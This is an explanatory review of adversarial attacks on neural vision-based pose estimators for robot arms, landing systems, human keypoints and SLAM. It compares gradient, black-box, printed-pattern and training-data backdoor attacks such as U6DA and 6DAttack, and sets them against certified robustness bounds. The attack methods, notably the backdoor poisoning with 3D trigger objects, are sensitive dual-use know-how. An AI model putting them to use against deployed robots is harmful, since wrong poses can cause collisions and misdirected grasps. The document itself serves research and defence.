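# Adversarial attacks on vision-based robot pose estimation and the case for certified guarantees

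## How robots estimate pose from images, and what attacks and certificates are

The pose of an object, camera or robot is its position and orientation relative to a reference frame. Position and orientation each take three numbers, so engineers speak of 6D pose. Vision-based pose estimation calculates pose from camera images, and neural networks now do most of the image processing. They can be accurate on ordinary images, but small, carefully chosen changes to those images can make the estimated pose badly wrong, and a robot that relies on the estimate then moves to the wrong place. Research on adversarial attacks looks for such changes, while research on certification tries to prove a limit on the error they can cause.

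Robot arms need to know an object's pose to pick it up. A camera on a tripod measures a cup's pose relative to itself, but the arm moves in a frame fixed to its own base, so the controller also needs the camera's pose relative to the arm. *Camera-to-Robot Pose Estimation from a Single Image* (Lee, Tremblay and colleagues, 2019) introduced DREAM, a system that estimates the camera's pose from one picture of the arm. When a Franka Panda arm used DREAM's estimate to move to points 10 cm above markers on a table, it stopped 27 mm from its target on average. The usual calibration, which needs a printed marker on the robot's hand and used ten images in that test, did about equally well.

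The same kind of calculation gives an aircraft's position relative to a runway, because the coordinates of the runway's corners are known. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) describes such a system as a backup in case GPS or the radio landing system fails during an approach.

### From image to pose

Some pose estimators compute the pose directly from the image. Others first locate chosen points in the image and then compute the pose from those points. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes this two-stage design as more accurate and more common.

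DREAM, for example, has two stages. It takes a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, and its network outputs a heatmap for each keypoint, which is a joint of the arm. The heatmap is a grid of scores in which a high score marks a likely place for that joint. During training, the target for each heatmap is a small round blob centred on the joint's true position, and the network is penalised for the squared difference between its output and the target.

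Software then turns each heatmap into a pair of image coordinates. The simplest rule takes the highest cell. DREAM smooths the map and takes a weighted average around the peak, which locates the joint to a fraction of a pixel. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) convert the scores across the whole grid into probabilities and take the mean position. An attack that adds a false peak affects these rules differently. If the software takes the highest cell, the false peak has no effect until it exceeds the true one, at which point the keypoint jumps to the false peak. A whole-grid average drifts towards the false peak as soon as that peak has any weight.

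The last step is geometry and involves no learning. Perspective-n-Point, or PnP, takes the keypoints' image coordinates $v_k$, their known 3D positions $p_k$ and the camera's calibration. In DREAM the 3D positions follow from the arm's joint angles; for a runway they come from its map coordinates. PnP searches for the rotation $R$ and translation $t$ that best explain the image:

$$(\hat R,\hat t)=\arg\min_{R,t}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left\|v_k-\pi(Rp_k+t)\right\|^2$$

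The function $\pi$ projects a 3D point into the image. For a point $q$ at depth $z$, $\pi(q) = Kq/z$, where the matrix $K$ holds the focal length and the image centre. *Pose Estimation for Robot Manipulators via Keypoint Optimization and Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Lu, Richter and Yip, 2020) uses the same expression for robot arms. Each term of the sum is the square of a reprojection error, the distance in pixels between where the network put the keypoint and where it would appear if $R$ and $t$ were right.

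Fischler and Bolles (1981) named the problem in *Random Sample Consensus* and asked how many points are needed to solve it. Two points leave infinitely many possible camera positions. Three leave a few, because each keypoint supplies two numbers and the pose has six unknowns. DREAM requires at least four keypoints for a stable answer.

The method has trouble when points drop out of view, as runway corners do late in an approach (*Keyline Detection with YOLO*, 2026). PnP can also return wildly wrong poses, since nothing in the formula rules them out. *CtRNet-X* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on real images of a robot arm about a metre long. Three versions of DREAM had mean errors between 17 and 113 metres, compared with 14 mm for the newer method. The same three versions scored 57 to 69 on a summary scale from 0 to 100, so more than half of the frames must have been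 reasonably accurate, and very large errors in a minority of frames must have raised the averages.

Direct regression replaces the whole chain with one network that outputs the pose. Engineers have no keypoints to inspect and no reprojection error to check, but anyone trying to prove something about the system has only a network to analyse, with no optimisation problem behind it. *6DAttack* (2025), a paper on backdoors (faults that an attacker plants through training data), treats PnP-based and end-to-end networks as the two mainstream designs and attacks both.

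Some controllers work without estimating pose. Chatterjee, Mullur and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing Inpainting for Keypoint Detection for Vision-Based Control of Robotic Manipulators*, steer an arm by comparing keypoints in the current image with their target positions, so a keypoint error directly affects the motion. They also note that DREAM was designed for one-off calibration, not continuous control. DREAM's error on a single image is therefore weak evidence of how a moving arm would behave.

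### Keypoint errors and pose errors

A keypoint error's effect on the pose estimate depends on its direction as well as its size. For example, an object 10 cm wide and 1 m from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels spans 600 × 0.10 / 1 = 60 pixels in the image. If the network places the object's two edges 57 pixels apart, the estimated distance is 600 × 0.10 / 57 = 1.053 m, an error of about 5 cm. If the network instead shifts both edges 3 pixels to the right, the object appears to have moved sideways by 3 × 1 / 600 = 0.005 m, or 5 mm. The sideways shift moves the keypoints further in total, but the pose error is about a tenth as large.

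The ratio of the distance error to the sideways error is roughly the object's distance divided by its width, so it grows as the object moves away. At 2 m the same object spans 30 pixels. Measuring its width as 27 pixels makes the estimated distance 22 cm too large, while a 3-pixel sideways error shifts the estimated position by 1 cm.

A runway seen from the approach path is an extreme case. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) simulated a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with its four corners as keypoints and random errors of about one pixel. They computed bounds that the pose error should exceed only with very small probability, even if one corner is badly misplaced and the monitoring software misses it. At 2 km from the runway, the bound was over 700 m along the direction of flight, but between 24 and 52 m sideways and vertically.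 These are bounds, not measured errors, but they show the same imbalance as the 10 cm example. This is partly because moving forward and tilting the camera shift the corners in almost the same way. When they assumed that another instrument supplied the orientation, the bound along the direction of flight fell to below 140 m.

Fitting a pose by least squares and discarding the keypoints that fit worst is an unreliable way to remove bad ones. Fischler and Bolles give an example with seven points, six of which lie close to a line. The seventh pulls the fitted line so far off that repeatedly deleting the worst-fitting point removes good points and keeps the bad one. Their alternative, random sample consensus (RANSAC), draws a minimal set of points at random, computes the pose from them, and counts how many of the other points fit that pose within a tolerance. If enough fit, it can refit the pose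 to all of them by least squares. If not, it draws again, and after a fixed number of draws it either uses the largest group found or reports failure. When half of the points are good and each draw takes four, it takes 16 draws on average to get one with only good points, and about 36 draws give a 90 percent chance of at least one.

RANSAC relies on bad points rarely fitting the same wrong answer. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary detector, whose mistakes tend to scatter, but an attacker has every reason to make the bad points agree. Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, examines this problem for methods that, like RANSAC, look for the largest consistent set of measurements. If the bad measurements outnumber the good ones and agree among themselves, the largest consistent set is the bad one, and the estimate can be arbitrarily far from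 the truth. This can happen without an attacker. In Carlone's example, a robot estimates its own motion from points in the image, and a large object moves in front of the camera. Most of the points fall on that object, so the robot gets its own motion wrong.

The errors can also fit a wrong pose so well that no keypoint looks bad. A camera 1.053 m away would record the edges 57 pixels apart, so the reprojection error is zero and RANSAC has nothing to reject. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues give the general form for small errors. Let $e$ be the vector of all keypoint errors, and let $H$ be the matrix that converts a small change of pose into shifts of the keypoints. PnP fits whatever part of $e$ a change of pose could have produced, leaving the residual $(I-HH^{\dagger})\,e$, where $H^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $H$. With four runway corners, $e$ has eight dimensions and a change of pose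 can account for six of them, so only errors in the other two appear in the residual. With twenty keypoints, errors in 34 of the 40 dimensions would appear. That helps greatly against accidental faults, but an attacker who controls all twenty keypoints can still confine the errors to the six dimensions that leave no residual.

### The usual score

Papers on object pose mostly report ADD, the average distance between model points. Take the points $x$ of the object's 3D model $M$, place them once by the true pose and once by the estimated pose, and average the distances between corresponding points:

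$$\mathrm{ADD}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}\left\|(Rx+t)-(\hat Rx+\hat t)\right\|$$

The survey *Recent Advances in 3D Object and Hand Pose Estimation* (2020) traces the ADD measure to work from 2012. By convention, a pose is correct if its ADD is below 10 percent of the object's diameter. *DPOD* (2019), a paper on an object pose detector, reports accuracy as the percentage of poses that meet this threshold, and this was still the standard measure on the LINEMOD benchmark when *RDPN6D* (2024) used it. For symmetric objects, researchers instead measure the distance to the nearest model point, because an object such as a plain bowl looks the same at any rotation about its axis.

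For an object 10 cm in diameter the limit is 1 cm, so the 5 mm sideways shift in the earlier example passes and the 5 cm depth error fails. ADD accuracy only counts passes. If an attack lowers it from 90 percent to 10 percent, most poses are off by more than a tenth of the diameter, but the score doesn't show whether they are off by 2 cm or 2 m, which is the important part for a robot. Lee and colleagues measure DREAM's accuracy differently, averaging the error over the arm's keypoints and using limits in millimetres. They found that 80 percent of results were within 20 mm with one camera and 23 percent with another.

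### Attacks

Write $x$ for the original image, $S(x)$ for the perturbation set, which contains every changed version of $x$ that the attacker may use, and $E(x')$ for the pose error on a changed image $x'$. The attacker looks for the image in $S(x)$ with the largest error:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x'\in S(x)}E(x')$$

Theau and Ducoffe use this definition for their runway system, with $E$ as the distance in metres between the estimated and the true position. They call the system robust on an image if the maximum error stays within a chosen safety limit. Instead of maximizing the error, an attacker can try to bring the estimate as close as possible to a chosen false pose.

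The most common choice of $S(x)$ limits how much each pixel value may change. Digital images usually store a pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a bound of 8 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8. Papers often write this bound as 8/255, because many networks take values from 0 to 1. A change this small is hard to see, but an image of the size DREAM uses has 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 such values, and the attacker can change each one independently.

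Other perturbation sets are closer to the changes that occur in real images. Theau and Ducoffe vary only two parameters, the camera's roll angle and the image's contrast. Luo and colleagues argue that independent pixel changes poorly describe weather, lighting or motion blur. Their set contains all blends of the original image with a few altered versions of it. This covers the full range of a change in brightness but not movement of the object or the camera.

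With pixel bounds, most attacks use the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each input value. The standard single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full bound $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the error:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x E(x)\right)$$

To a first approximation, the error then grows by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, so nearly a million tiny changes to the image can together change the error a lot. This approximation holds only close to $x$. Iterative attacks, the best known being projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each, and pull any value that has left the allowed range back into it. They need more computation and usually find larger errors.

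In a two-stage system, the gradient must also pass through PnP, but ordinary PnP software does not compute it. Theau and Ducoffe used a differentiable version of PnP for their gradient attack. An attacker can also target the heatmaps or the keypoints, since errors there lead to errors in the pose that PnP computes.

Gradient attacks of this kind are white-box attacks because they need the network's internal weights. A black-box attacker, who does not have the weights, can try many inputs and keep those that make the output worse, or compute the perturbation on a similar network and hope that it also works on the target. White-box attacks are normally stronger, but in the runway tests of Theau and Ducoffe, a black-box search over roll angles found worse errors than the gradient attack did.

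### Certificates

Let $M(x)$ be the largest error that any image in $S(x)$ can cause. An attacker who produces an image with an error of 4 cm has shown that $M(x)$ is at least 4 cm. A stronger attack might find more, and a failed attack proves nothing. A certificate bounds the same quantity from above. It is a proof that

$$M(x)=\max_{x'\in S(x)}E(x')\le U$$

for some stated number $U$. Suppose $U$ is 9 cm and the best known attack reaches 4 cm. A task that tolerates 10 cm is then safe from everything in $S(x)$, and a task that tolerates 3 cm is not. For a task that tolerates 6 cm the question stays open until somebody finds a better attack or a tighter proof.

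Luo and colleagues' certificate has separate limits for each of the three rotation angles and three position coordinates, and these limits must hold for every blend in the set. The certificate is local, meaning that it applies to one starting image and its perturbations but not to the next video frame. It also doesn't cover changes outside the set, so a proof about brightness gives no protection against a printed pattern stuck to the object. Statistical methods give a weaker certificate, whose bound holds with a stated probability.

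A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It is sound if it confirms a property only when the property holds, and complete if it confirms the property whenever it holds. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because one that never confirms anything is also sound. Completeness takes a lot of computation, so for large networks researchers often settle for soundness. One common approach computes a simple shape that encloses the reachable set, which is all the outputs the network can produce from $S(x)$, and checks whether the whole shape stays within the limit. Since the shape is bigger than the set, it can cross the limit even when no real output does, and the verifier then leaves a robust case unproved. The verified rate, the share of test cases that a sound verifier proves robust, can therefore be lower than the share that is actually robust, but never higher.

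In aviation, certification also means the approval an authority gives before an aircraft or system may enter service. The paper by Beyer Bruvik and colleagues uses both senses. Its abstract mentions the integrity guarantees that certification demands, meaning regulatory approval, and its review of earlier work credits Luo and colleagues with certifying pose estimators, meaning mathematical proof. A proof that the error stays below 9 cm around one image is at most one piece of evidence in an application for approval.

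## Attacks tested on recorded images

Most evidence that attacks can mislead pose estimators comes from recorded images whose true poses are known. Researchers change the images, run the estimator again and compare the new error with the old one. This lets them test thousands of images under the same conditions, but the results depend on the threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change.

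### Object pose

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation*, presented U6DA, which they describe as the first attack on networks that estimate an object's 6D pose from a colour image. Two-stage estimators looked hard to attack at the time, because RANSAC discards bad points and ordinary PnP software gives no gradient. Zhang and colleagues avoided both obstacles by designing images to confuse a segmentation network, which marks the pixels belonging to an object. They expected the same images to confuse pose estimators, because a pose estimator has to find the object before it can work out the pose.

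They trained a common segmentation network, UNet, on LINEMOD, which has pictures of 13 household objects. For each test image they computed an attention map, which shows how much each part of the picture contributes to UNet's decision about the object. They moved a copy of this map 110 to 160 pixels both sideways and vertically, and then changed the image until its own attention map resembled the moved copy. If $A(x')$ is the attention map of the changed image and $A_{\text{shift}}$ is the moved copy, the attack minimises

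$$L(x')=\left\|A(x')-A_{\text{shift}}\right\|_1$$

in five steps. Each step moves every pixel value up or down by 3.2 levels, following a running sum of the gradients, so the total change is at most 16 levels out of 255. The finished images then go to the pose networks. This is a black-box transfer attack, since the gradients come from UNet alone.

The mean ADD accuracy on LINEMOD, in percent, changed as follows:

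| Network | Input | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDR-Net | colour | 93.69 | 0.35 |
| CDPN | colour | 88.85 | 11.05 |
| PVNet | colour | 85.34 | 18.60 |
| FFB6D | colour and depth | 99.78 | 89.45 |
| PVN3D | colour and depth | 99.32 | 93.05 |
| DenseFusion | colour and depth | 95.34 | 94.79 |

GDR-Net, which outputs the pose directly, got no pose right for 11 of the 13 objects. CDPN and PVNet both finish with RANSAC and PnP. CDPN predicts a 3D object coordinate for each pixel, while PVNet has each pixel vote on the keypoints' locations. PVNet's accuracy under attack ranged from 0.19 percent for the driller to 41.47 percent for the iron. Zhang and colleagues plotted PVNet's votes and found that the whole pattern had moved and was slightly deformed. That fits the earlier point that RANSAC can't remove errors that are consistent with each other.

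The damage depends on more than the size of the change. On one object, a bench vise, PVNet's clean accuracy was 99.52 percent. An older transfer attack computed on the same UNet reduced it to 91.18 percent, a standard iterative gradient attack to 51.93 percent, and U6DA to 19.65 percent.

The test was also not fully black-box, because Zhang and colleagues used PVNet's scores on the bench vise to choose how far to move the map and to compare segmentation networks. PVNet would have kept 46.12 percent with UNet++ instead of UNet, and 40.69 percent with four segmentation networks combined. An attacker who couldn't try the images on the target might easily have picked a less effective option. The attacker also needs labelled pictures of the same objects to train the segmentation network.

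Higher accuracy on clean images did not make GDR-Net more robust. On LINEMOD Occlusion, a harder dataset where other things partly hide the objects, it scored 47.39 percent on clean images, 24.89 with changes of up to 8 levels and 9.57 with changes of up to 16. A second version, trained with more realistic computer-generated images, scored 56.15 on clean images but 17.28 and 5.44 under the same attacks.

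Depth helped a great deal on average, but not for every object. FFB6D fell from 98.76 to 51.71 percent on the ape figurine, and PVN3D fell from 99.30 to 49.85 percent on the driller. Zhang and colleagues changed only the colour image, which is UNet's only input, and left the depth map intact. The table therefore doesn't show how the models would perform against an attacker who can also alter the depth map.

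Zhang and colleagues also tested two simple defences, again with PVNet and the bench vise. JPEG compression, which could remove the perturbation by discarding fine detail, lowered accuracy on the attacked images from 19.65 to 1.74 percent. Pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with their neighbours, raised it from 19.65 to 20.25 percent. They give no score for compressed images without the attack, so compression may have caused part of the loss. A test on one object is also weak evidence about either defence.

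### Human keypoints

Human pose estimators locate joints such as elbows and knees in an image. Most have no PnP step, so attacks on them test keypoint detection separately from geometry. Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) ran white-box attacks on six network designs in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*. They counted a joint as correct if the network placed it within half a head's length of its true position, and they reported each network's score under attack as a percentage of its score on clean images.

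Heatmap networks withstood attacks better than networks that output coordinates directly. Under an attack with a bound of 8 levels and ten gradient steps, DeepPose, a direct-regression network, kept 6.8 percent of its clean score, while a heatmap network built on the same backbone kept 17.3 percent. Only DeepPose had prior training on a large image collection, which Shah and colleagues found to improve robustness, so the comparison if anything understates the advantage of heatmaps. The best network, which also models how the parts of the body connect, kept 21.6 percent.

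A stronger attack removed most of that advantage. After 100 steps within the same bound, every network kept less than 5 percent of its clean score. When the attack aimed for a chosen false pose, 100 steps put about 90 percent of the joints where the attacker wanted them. Shah and colleagues suggest that heatmaps resist weaker attacks because the training loss is only loosely tied to the position of the peak. An attack can therefore raise the loss by distorting parts of the map that don't affect the keypoint. If so, heatmaps slow the attacker's search but add little protection.

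A single-step attack alone can make a network look more robust than it is. With a single-step attack of 8 levels, the least affected network kept about 75 percent of its clean score, but with ten steps it kept only about 20 percent.

Checking the shape of the heatmaps would not reliably reveal the attack. Shah and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare the predicted peaks with the ideal round blob. The divergence averaged 0.00064 on clean images, 0.00090 under the untargeted attack and 0.00102 under the targeted one. Under attack, the network produced a normal-looking peak in the wrong place, although targeted attacks often left a second peak at the true joint.

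They also computed universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker can add to any image without further calculation. With a bound of 16 levels, these cut the networks' scores to an average of 9.9 percent of their clean values on images not used to compute the patterns. Patterns made for one network lowered another's scores by only 30 to 40 percent on average, and worked best when the two networks had similar designs. A pattern computed for a stacked-hourglass network, a common heatmap design, left a related network with 47 percent of its clean score and DeepPose with 74 percent.

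Papers often describe changes of this size as imperceptible. Shah and colleagues tested this claim by showing 31 pairs of original and altered images, side by side, to 36 people. From the ratings, they estimated a 48 percent chance that a person would notice a change of 8 levels and a 78 percent chance for 16 levels, the bound that U6DA uses. Someone watching a robot's video without the original for comparison would probably notice less often.

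Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, assume a much weaker attacker, who sees only the keypoints that the network outputs. Their attack starts by adding strong random noise to a video frame. It then tries 30 random variations per round for 15 rounds and keeps whichever moves the keypoints furthest from their positions on the clean frame. The next frame starts from the perturbation found for the last one. To compare two poses the attack uses object keypoint similarity, or OKS:

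$$\mathrm{OKS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2s^2\kappa_i^2}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of visible keypoints, $d_i$ is the distance between the two positions of keypoint $i$, $s$ is the size of the person in the image, and $\kappa_i$ is a tolerance that differs between joints. The score is 1 when the two poses are identical.

On sports videos from the Penn Action dataset, the similarity between the estimated and true poses fell by 0.08 to 0.15, depending on the network. For a ResNet-50 estimator, it fell from 0.736 to 0.605. Random noise with the same limit and number of tries lowered it to 0.692, so noise alone accounts for about a third of the loss. Few of the other studies include this control.

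The ResNet-50 system uses one network to detect the person and another to locate joints inside the detected box, and much of the damage also came from the detector. When Mroczek and Kepski gave the system the boxes found on the clean frames, the loss shrank from 0.132 to 0.054, and with the true boxes it shrank to 0.041. Many robot systems also crop the image around a detected object before estimating its pose, and a test that supplies the correct crop would not reveal this weakness.

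The attack can need 902 queries per frame, or about 27,000 queries per second for live video at 30 frames per second. In this form, it suits recorded video better than a moving robot.

### Camera motion and mapping

A vehicle can estimate its own movement by comparing consecutive camera frames. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation*, Chawla, Varma and colleagues (2022) attacked SC-Depth, which uses one network to estimate the rotation and translation between two frames and another to estimate depth. They had white-box access and tested their attacks on two KITTI driving sequences of 1,591 and 1,201 images. An untargeted attack that changed pixel values by up to 16 levels made the average error in each step about 2.5 to 3.3 times as large.

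Targeted attacks caused much larger errors with smaller changes to the images. Chawla and colleagues took the network's estimate for each pair of frames, reversed the sign of the yaw (the left or right turn), and used the result as the target. With a bound of 4 levels, the rotation error was about 18 times as large as on clean images, and the translation error about 5 times. Even 1 level made the rotation error about 5 times as large and put loops into the estimated route. Making the network report backward motion was harder, and at 4 levels the translation error only a little more than doubled.

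These errors accumulate because the system adds up the small movements to get the vehicle's route. Suppose the vehicle turns 90 degrees left and a fully successful attack makes the system estimate a turn of 90 degrees right. The estimated heading is then 180 degrees off, and the system maps every later movement in the wrong direction, even if the attack stops. Average error per step is therefore a poor guide to the final position error.

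The attack computes changes for each pair of frames separately, but every frame except the first and last in a sequence belongs to two pairs, so it can receive two different changes. An attacker who altered the camera feed itself would have to use the same altered frame in both pairs, which should be harder.

The attack transferred poorly to other networks. On two other motion estimators, the untargeted changes had no clear effect, while the targeted ones increased the drift without destroying the shape of the route. The attack also barely affected SC-Depth's own depth network, whose error rose by at most 4 percent, although it was trained together with the attacked network. U6DA transferred much better between tasks, probably because segmentation and object pose both depend on finding the same object in the image. Transfer seems to depend on whether two networks use the same parts of the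 image, which training them together doesn't guarantee.

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) software builds a map and tracks the camera within it. It can recover from errors in several ways, such as recognising a previously visited place and correcting the map. Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, tested whether these methods were enough to protect GCN-SLAM, which uses a neural network to pick out trackable points in each frame. They computed single-step perturbations on an ordinary image classifier and added them to recorded indoor sequences, so the attacker needed no access to GCN-SLAM's network.

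The results varied a lot between sequences. In one, where the camera turned around a room, GCN-SLAM tracked every clean frame but lost 75.7 percent of frames at a perturbation strength of 0.05. (If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as is common, 0.05 is about 13 levels out of 255.) In another, filmed around a desk, it lost no frames even at 0.30, although its average position error rose from 2 to 14 cm. Gkeka and colleagues attribute the difference to the small camera movements and the many objects on the desk.

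Some of the failures look partly random. When the attack perturbed only the areas around detected objects in the room-turning sequence, GCN-SLAM lost no frames at strengths up to 0.10, 75.8 percent at 0.15, and none at 0.30. In a second desk sequence, it lost 91.9 percent at the weakest setting, 0.005, and none at 0.05. The paper does not report a test with random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the adversarial pattern.

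The same perturbations affected DXSLAM, a second system with a learned point detector. In the room-turning sequence, the share of frames it lost rose from 9.3 to 95.7 percent at a perturbation strength of 0.05. DXSLAM was unreliable even without the attack, though. In a sequence covering a whole room, it lost 51.7 percent of the clean frames but only 15.8 percent of the frames perturbed at 0.05.

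When Gkeka and colleagues perturbed the depth images, GCN-SLAM failed to estimate a single pose, whether or not they also changed the colour images. The depth-based object estimators in Zhang and colleagues' tests had looked robust, but those tests left the depth map intact. Because the two studies tested different systems, we can't conclude that FFB6D or DenseFusion would fail in the same way, but the GCN-SLAM result is a good reason to include attacks on the depth input when testing any system that uses depth.

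### Newer pose models

Several of the networks in these studies are now old. DUSt3R and MASt3R are newer models that estimate a scene's 3D shape from a few photographs, and software then works out the camera poses from that shape. Such models rely heavily on the background when they have only a few views of an object, and *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) exploits this.

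Ding and colleagues placed the object on a disc made of $N$ identical wedges, which looks the same after a turn of $360/N$ degrees. With six wedges, two cameras 60 degrees apart around the table see the same background pattern, and the model tends to predict the same viewing direction for both. They found that even a disc made from an ordinary scanned desktop texture disrupted several models.

Ding and colleagues then optimised the texture using rendered scenes and white-box access to DUSt3R. The software finds camera poses by iterative alignment, which made it difficult to get a gradient, so they used its direct output, a 3D coordinate for each pixel. They measured the direction in which those coordinates increase across the disc. This direction follows the camera's orientation, so changing the segment until the directions matched in any two views pushed the estimated orientations together.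 The attack can change each pixel of the disc by any amount, unlike attacks that add faint noise to the whole image. The researchers also tested printed discs.

VGGT, another recent model, estimates camera poses, depth and 3D points in a single pass. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) describes a generator network that computes matching perturbations for a whole sequence of views, also in one pass. Once trained, the generator needs no further optimisation for a new sequence, which removes much of the delay that makes iterative attacks hard to use on live video.

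FoundationPose is the closest current counterpart to PVNet and DenseFusion for robot arms. NVIDIA's model card describes it as a general model for estimating and tracking object poses. It takes a colour image, a depth map and a 3D model of the object, and needs no retraining for new objects. There appears to be no published adversarial attack on it. The older results give reasons to test its colour and depth inputs, separately and together, but they don't predict its error.

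### Backdoors

A backdoor attacker interferes before the network has finished training. *6DAttack* assumes an attacker who can alter part of a training dataset and publish it, or publish a network trained on it, but who can't control how the victim trains. The attacker chooses a 3D object, such as a toy or a banana, as the trigger, renders it into some of the training images, and replaces the correct pose in those images' labels with a false one. The trained network should then work normally until the trigger appears. Because the trigger is 3D, the attacker can render it from many angles so that the network learns to react to it from different viewpoints.

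The false labels take a different form for each type of network. PVNet learns to give each pixel $p$ on the object a unit vector pointing towards keypoint $c_k$:

$$v_k(p)=\frac{c_k-p}{\left\|c_k-p\right\|}$$

The attacker moves each keypoint in the label by a fixed offset, so the vectors point to the wrong place and PnP computes a wrong pose from the moved keypoints. End-to-end networks have no keypoints, so the attacker instead changes the position and orientation in the pose label by a fixed amount. If the network also uses depth, the trigger has to appear in the depth map too. Irregular changes work badly for both kinds of network because they give the network no consistent rule to learn.

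The table gives results with triggers in 15 percent of the training images. All scores are ADD accuracy in percent. The last column compares the network's output with the attacker's false pose instead of the true one.

| Network | Object and trigger | Clean images, normal training | Clean images, backdoored | Triggered images, match with false pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFusion | cracker box, mouse | 100.00 | 99.86 | 97.70 |
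| DenseFusion | pitcher, banana | 99.85 | 99.85 | 95.44 |
| PoseDiffusion | apple, Rubik's cube | 71.79 | 71.52 | 71.29 |
| PVNet | can, mouse | 54.39 | 17.99 | 15.48 |
| PVNet | cat, mouse | 38.13 | 36.82 | 9.20 |
| PVNet | cracker box, Rubik's cube | 53.92 | 46.61 | 34.25 |

*6DAttack* reports a 100 percent success rate for every backdoored network, even with triggers in only 5 percent of the images. An attack counts as successful if the pose is more than 5 cm and 5 degrees off, with an ADD above a tenth of the object's diameter and an average image error above 5 pixels, whether or not the network outputs the pose the attacker chose. DenseFusion usually came close to the chosen pose, which on a robot arm could let an attacker decide where the gripper goes. PVNet usually gave some other wrong pose, which would mostly cause failed grasps and collisions.

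The claim that backdoored networks keep their clean accuracy holds well for the end-to-end networks on the ADD measure, but less well on a stricter one. DenseFusion placed the clean cracker box within 5 cm and 5 degrees in every image after normal training, but in 91.46 percent of images after the 15 percent backdoor. PVNet lost so much accuracy on the can that its owner would probably notice. Its score for the can was already low after normal training, at 54.39 percent against 95.86 percent in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so these results may not carry over to a well-trained PVNet.

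The attack does not need much poisoned data. LINEMOD has about 1,200 images per object, and *6DAttack* used 80 percent of them for training, so 5 percent of the training set is roughly 50 images. Poisoning that share was enough for a 100 percent attack success rate against PVNet on the can, while PVNet's clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

As a defence, the experimenters took one network with a 5 percent backdoor and retrained it on clean images. When the trigger was present, the network's pose estimate moved away from the attacker's target but stayed wrong, and the success rate did not change. Clean images contain no trigger, so retraining on them does little to remove the network's response to it. The experimenters tested only this simple defence, not methods that search for the trigger.

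A network with a valid certificate can also contain a backdoor. Suppose a verifier proves, for each of 1,000 clean test images, that the pose error stays below 2 cm as long as no pixel value changes by more than 8 levels. A trigger of 60 by 60 pixels covers about 1 percent of a 640 by 480 image, but may change many of the pixels it covers by 100 levels or more. The image with the trigger is therefore outside all 1,000 sets of images covered by the proofs, so the network can be wrong by any amount when the trigger appears, even though the proofs are correct.

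Starting the certification from an image that contains the trigger would expose the fault if the certificate measures error from the true pose. If it measures only how far the output moves from the network's original output, the network can pass by giving the same wrong pose for every perturbed version of the image. In practice, the tester doesn't know what the trigger is. A proof could rule out a trigger only if the perturbation set included objects of unknown shape, appearance and position, a far larger set than small changes to pixel values.

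### Access to the camera feed and effects on the robot

Researchers who test attacks on recorded images usually assume that an attacker can change the pixels after the camera captures them and before the network receives them. On a robot, this requires access to the camera, its connection or the onboard computer. An attacker with that access might find it simpler to replace the whole image, or to change the pose after the network computes it. For one version of Gkeka and colleagues' attack, the attacker must also measure the robot's processing time, because the attack perturbs a frame only when SLAM took unusually long to process the previous one. This version changed only 39 percent of the frames but did almost as much damage as perturbing all of them.

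Tests on real robots may still assume that the attacker has access to the robot's software. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) reports outdoor tests with a mobile robot and a drone that found their position by matching camera frames against 500 stored images. The experimenters computed the perturbations beforehand, loaded them onto the robot's computer and inserted them into the localisation software once per second. Position errors, measured against GPS on six routes, increased. The tests show that such perturbations can work during live operation, but a real attacker would first have to obtain the software access that the experimenters already had.

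To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to get poisoned data or a poisoned network to the victim. After that, the attacker only needs to put a trigger object in front of the camera. But *6DAttack* rendered its triggers into existing pictures, so its results don't show how reliably a real toy or banana would trigger the backdoor under different lighting, at other distances or when partly hidden. A printed patch also has to work under these changes, but it requires access only to the scene.

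A wrong pose also does not always make the robot fail. *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability* (2026), a paper on simulated grasp planning, makes this point in its title. For example, a gripper that opens to 8 cm has 1 cm of clearance on each side of a box 6 cm wide if it approaches along the centre line. It could still grasp the box with a sideways error of 8 mm, but an error of 2 cm would drive a finger into the box. An error of 2 cm along the length of a long box might make no difference. ADD accuracy reflects neither the direction of the error nor the clearance the task allows.

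The robot's other software also affects the outcome of an attack. A controller might reject a pose that jumps 30 cm between two frames but accept an error that grows by 1 mm per frame. At 30 frames per second, the second error would reach 3 cm after one second. None of the dataset studies of object pose tests such a check.

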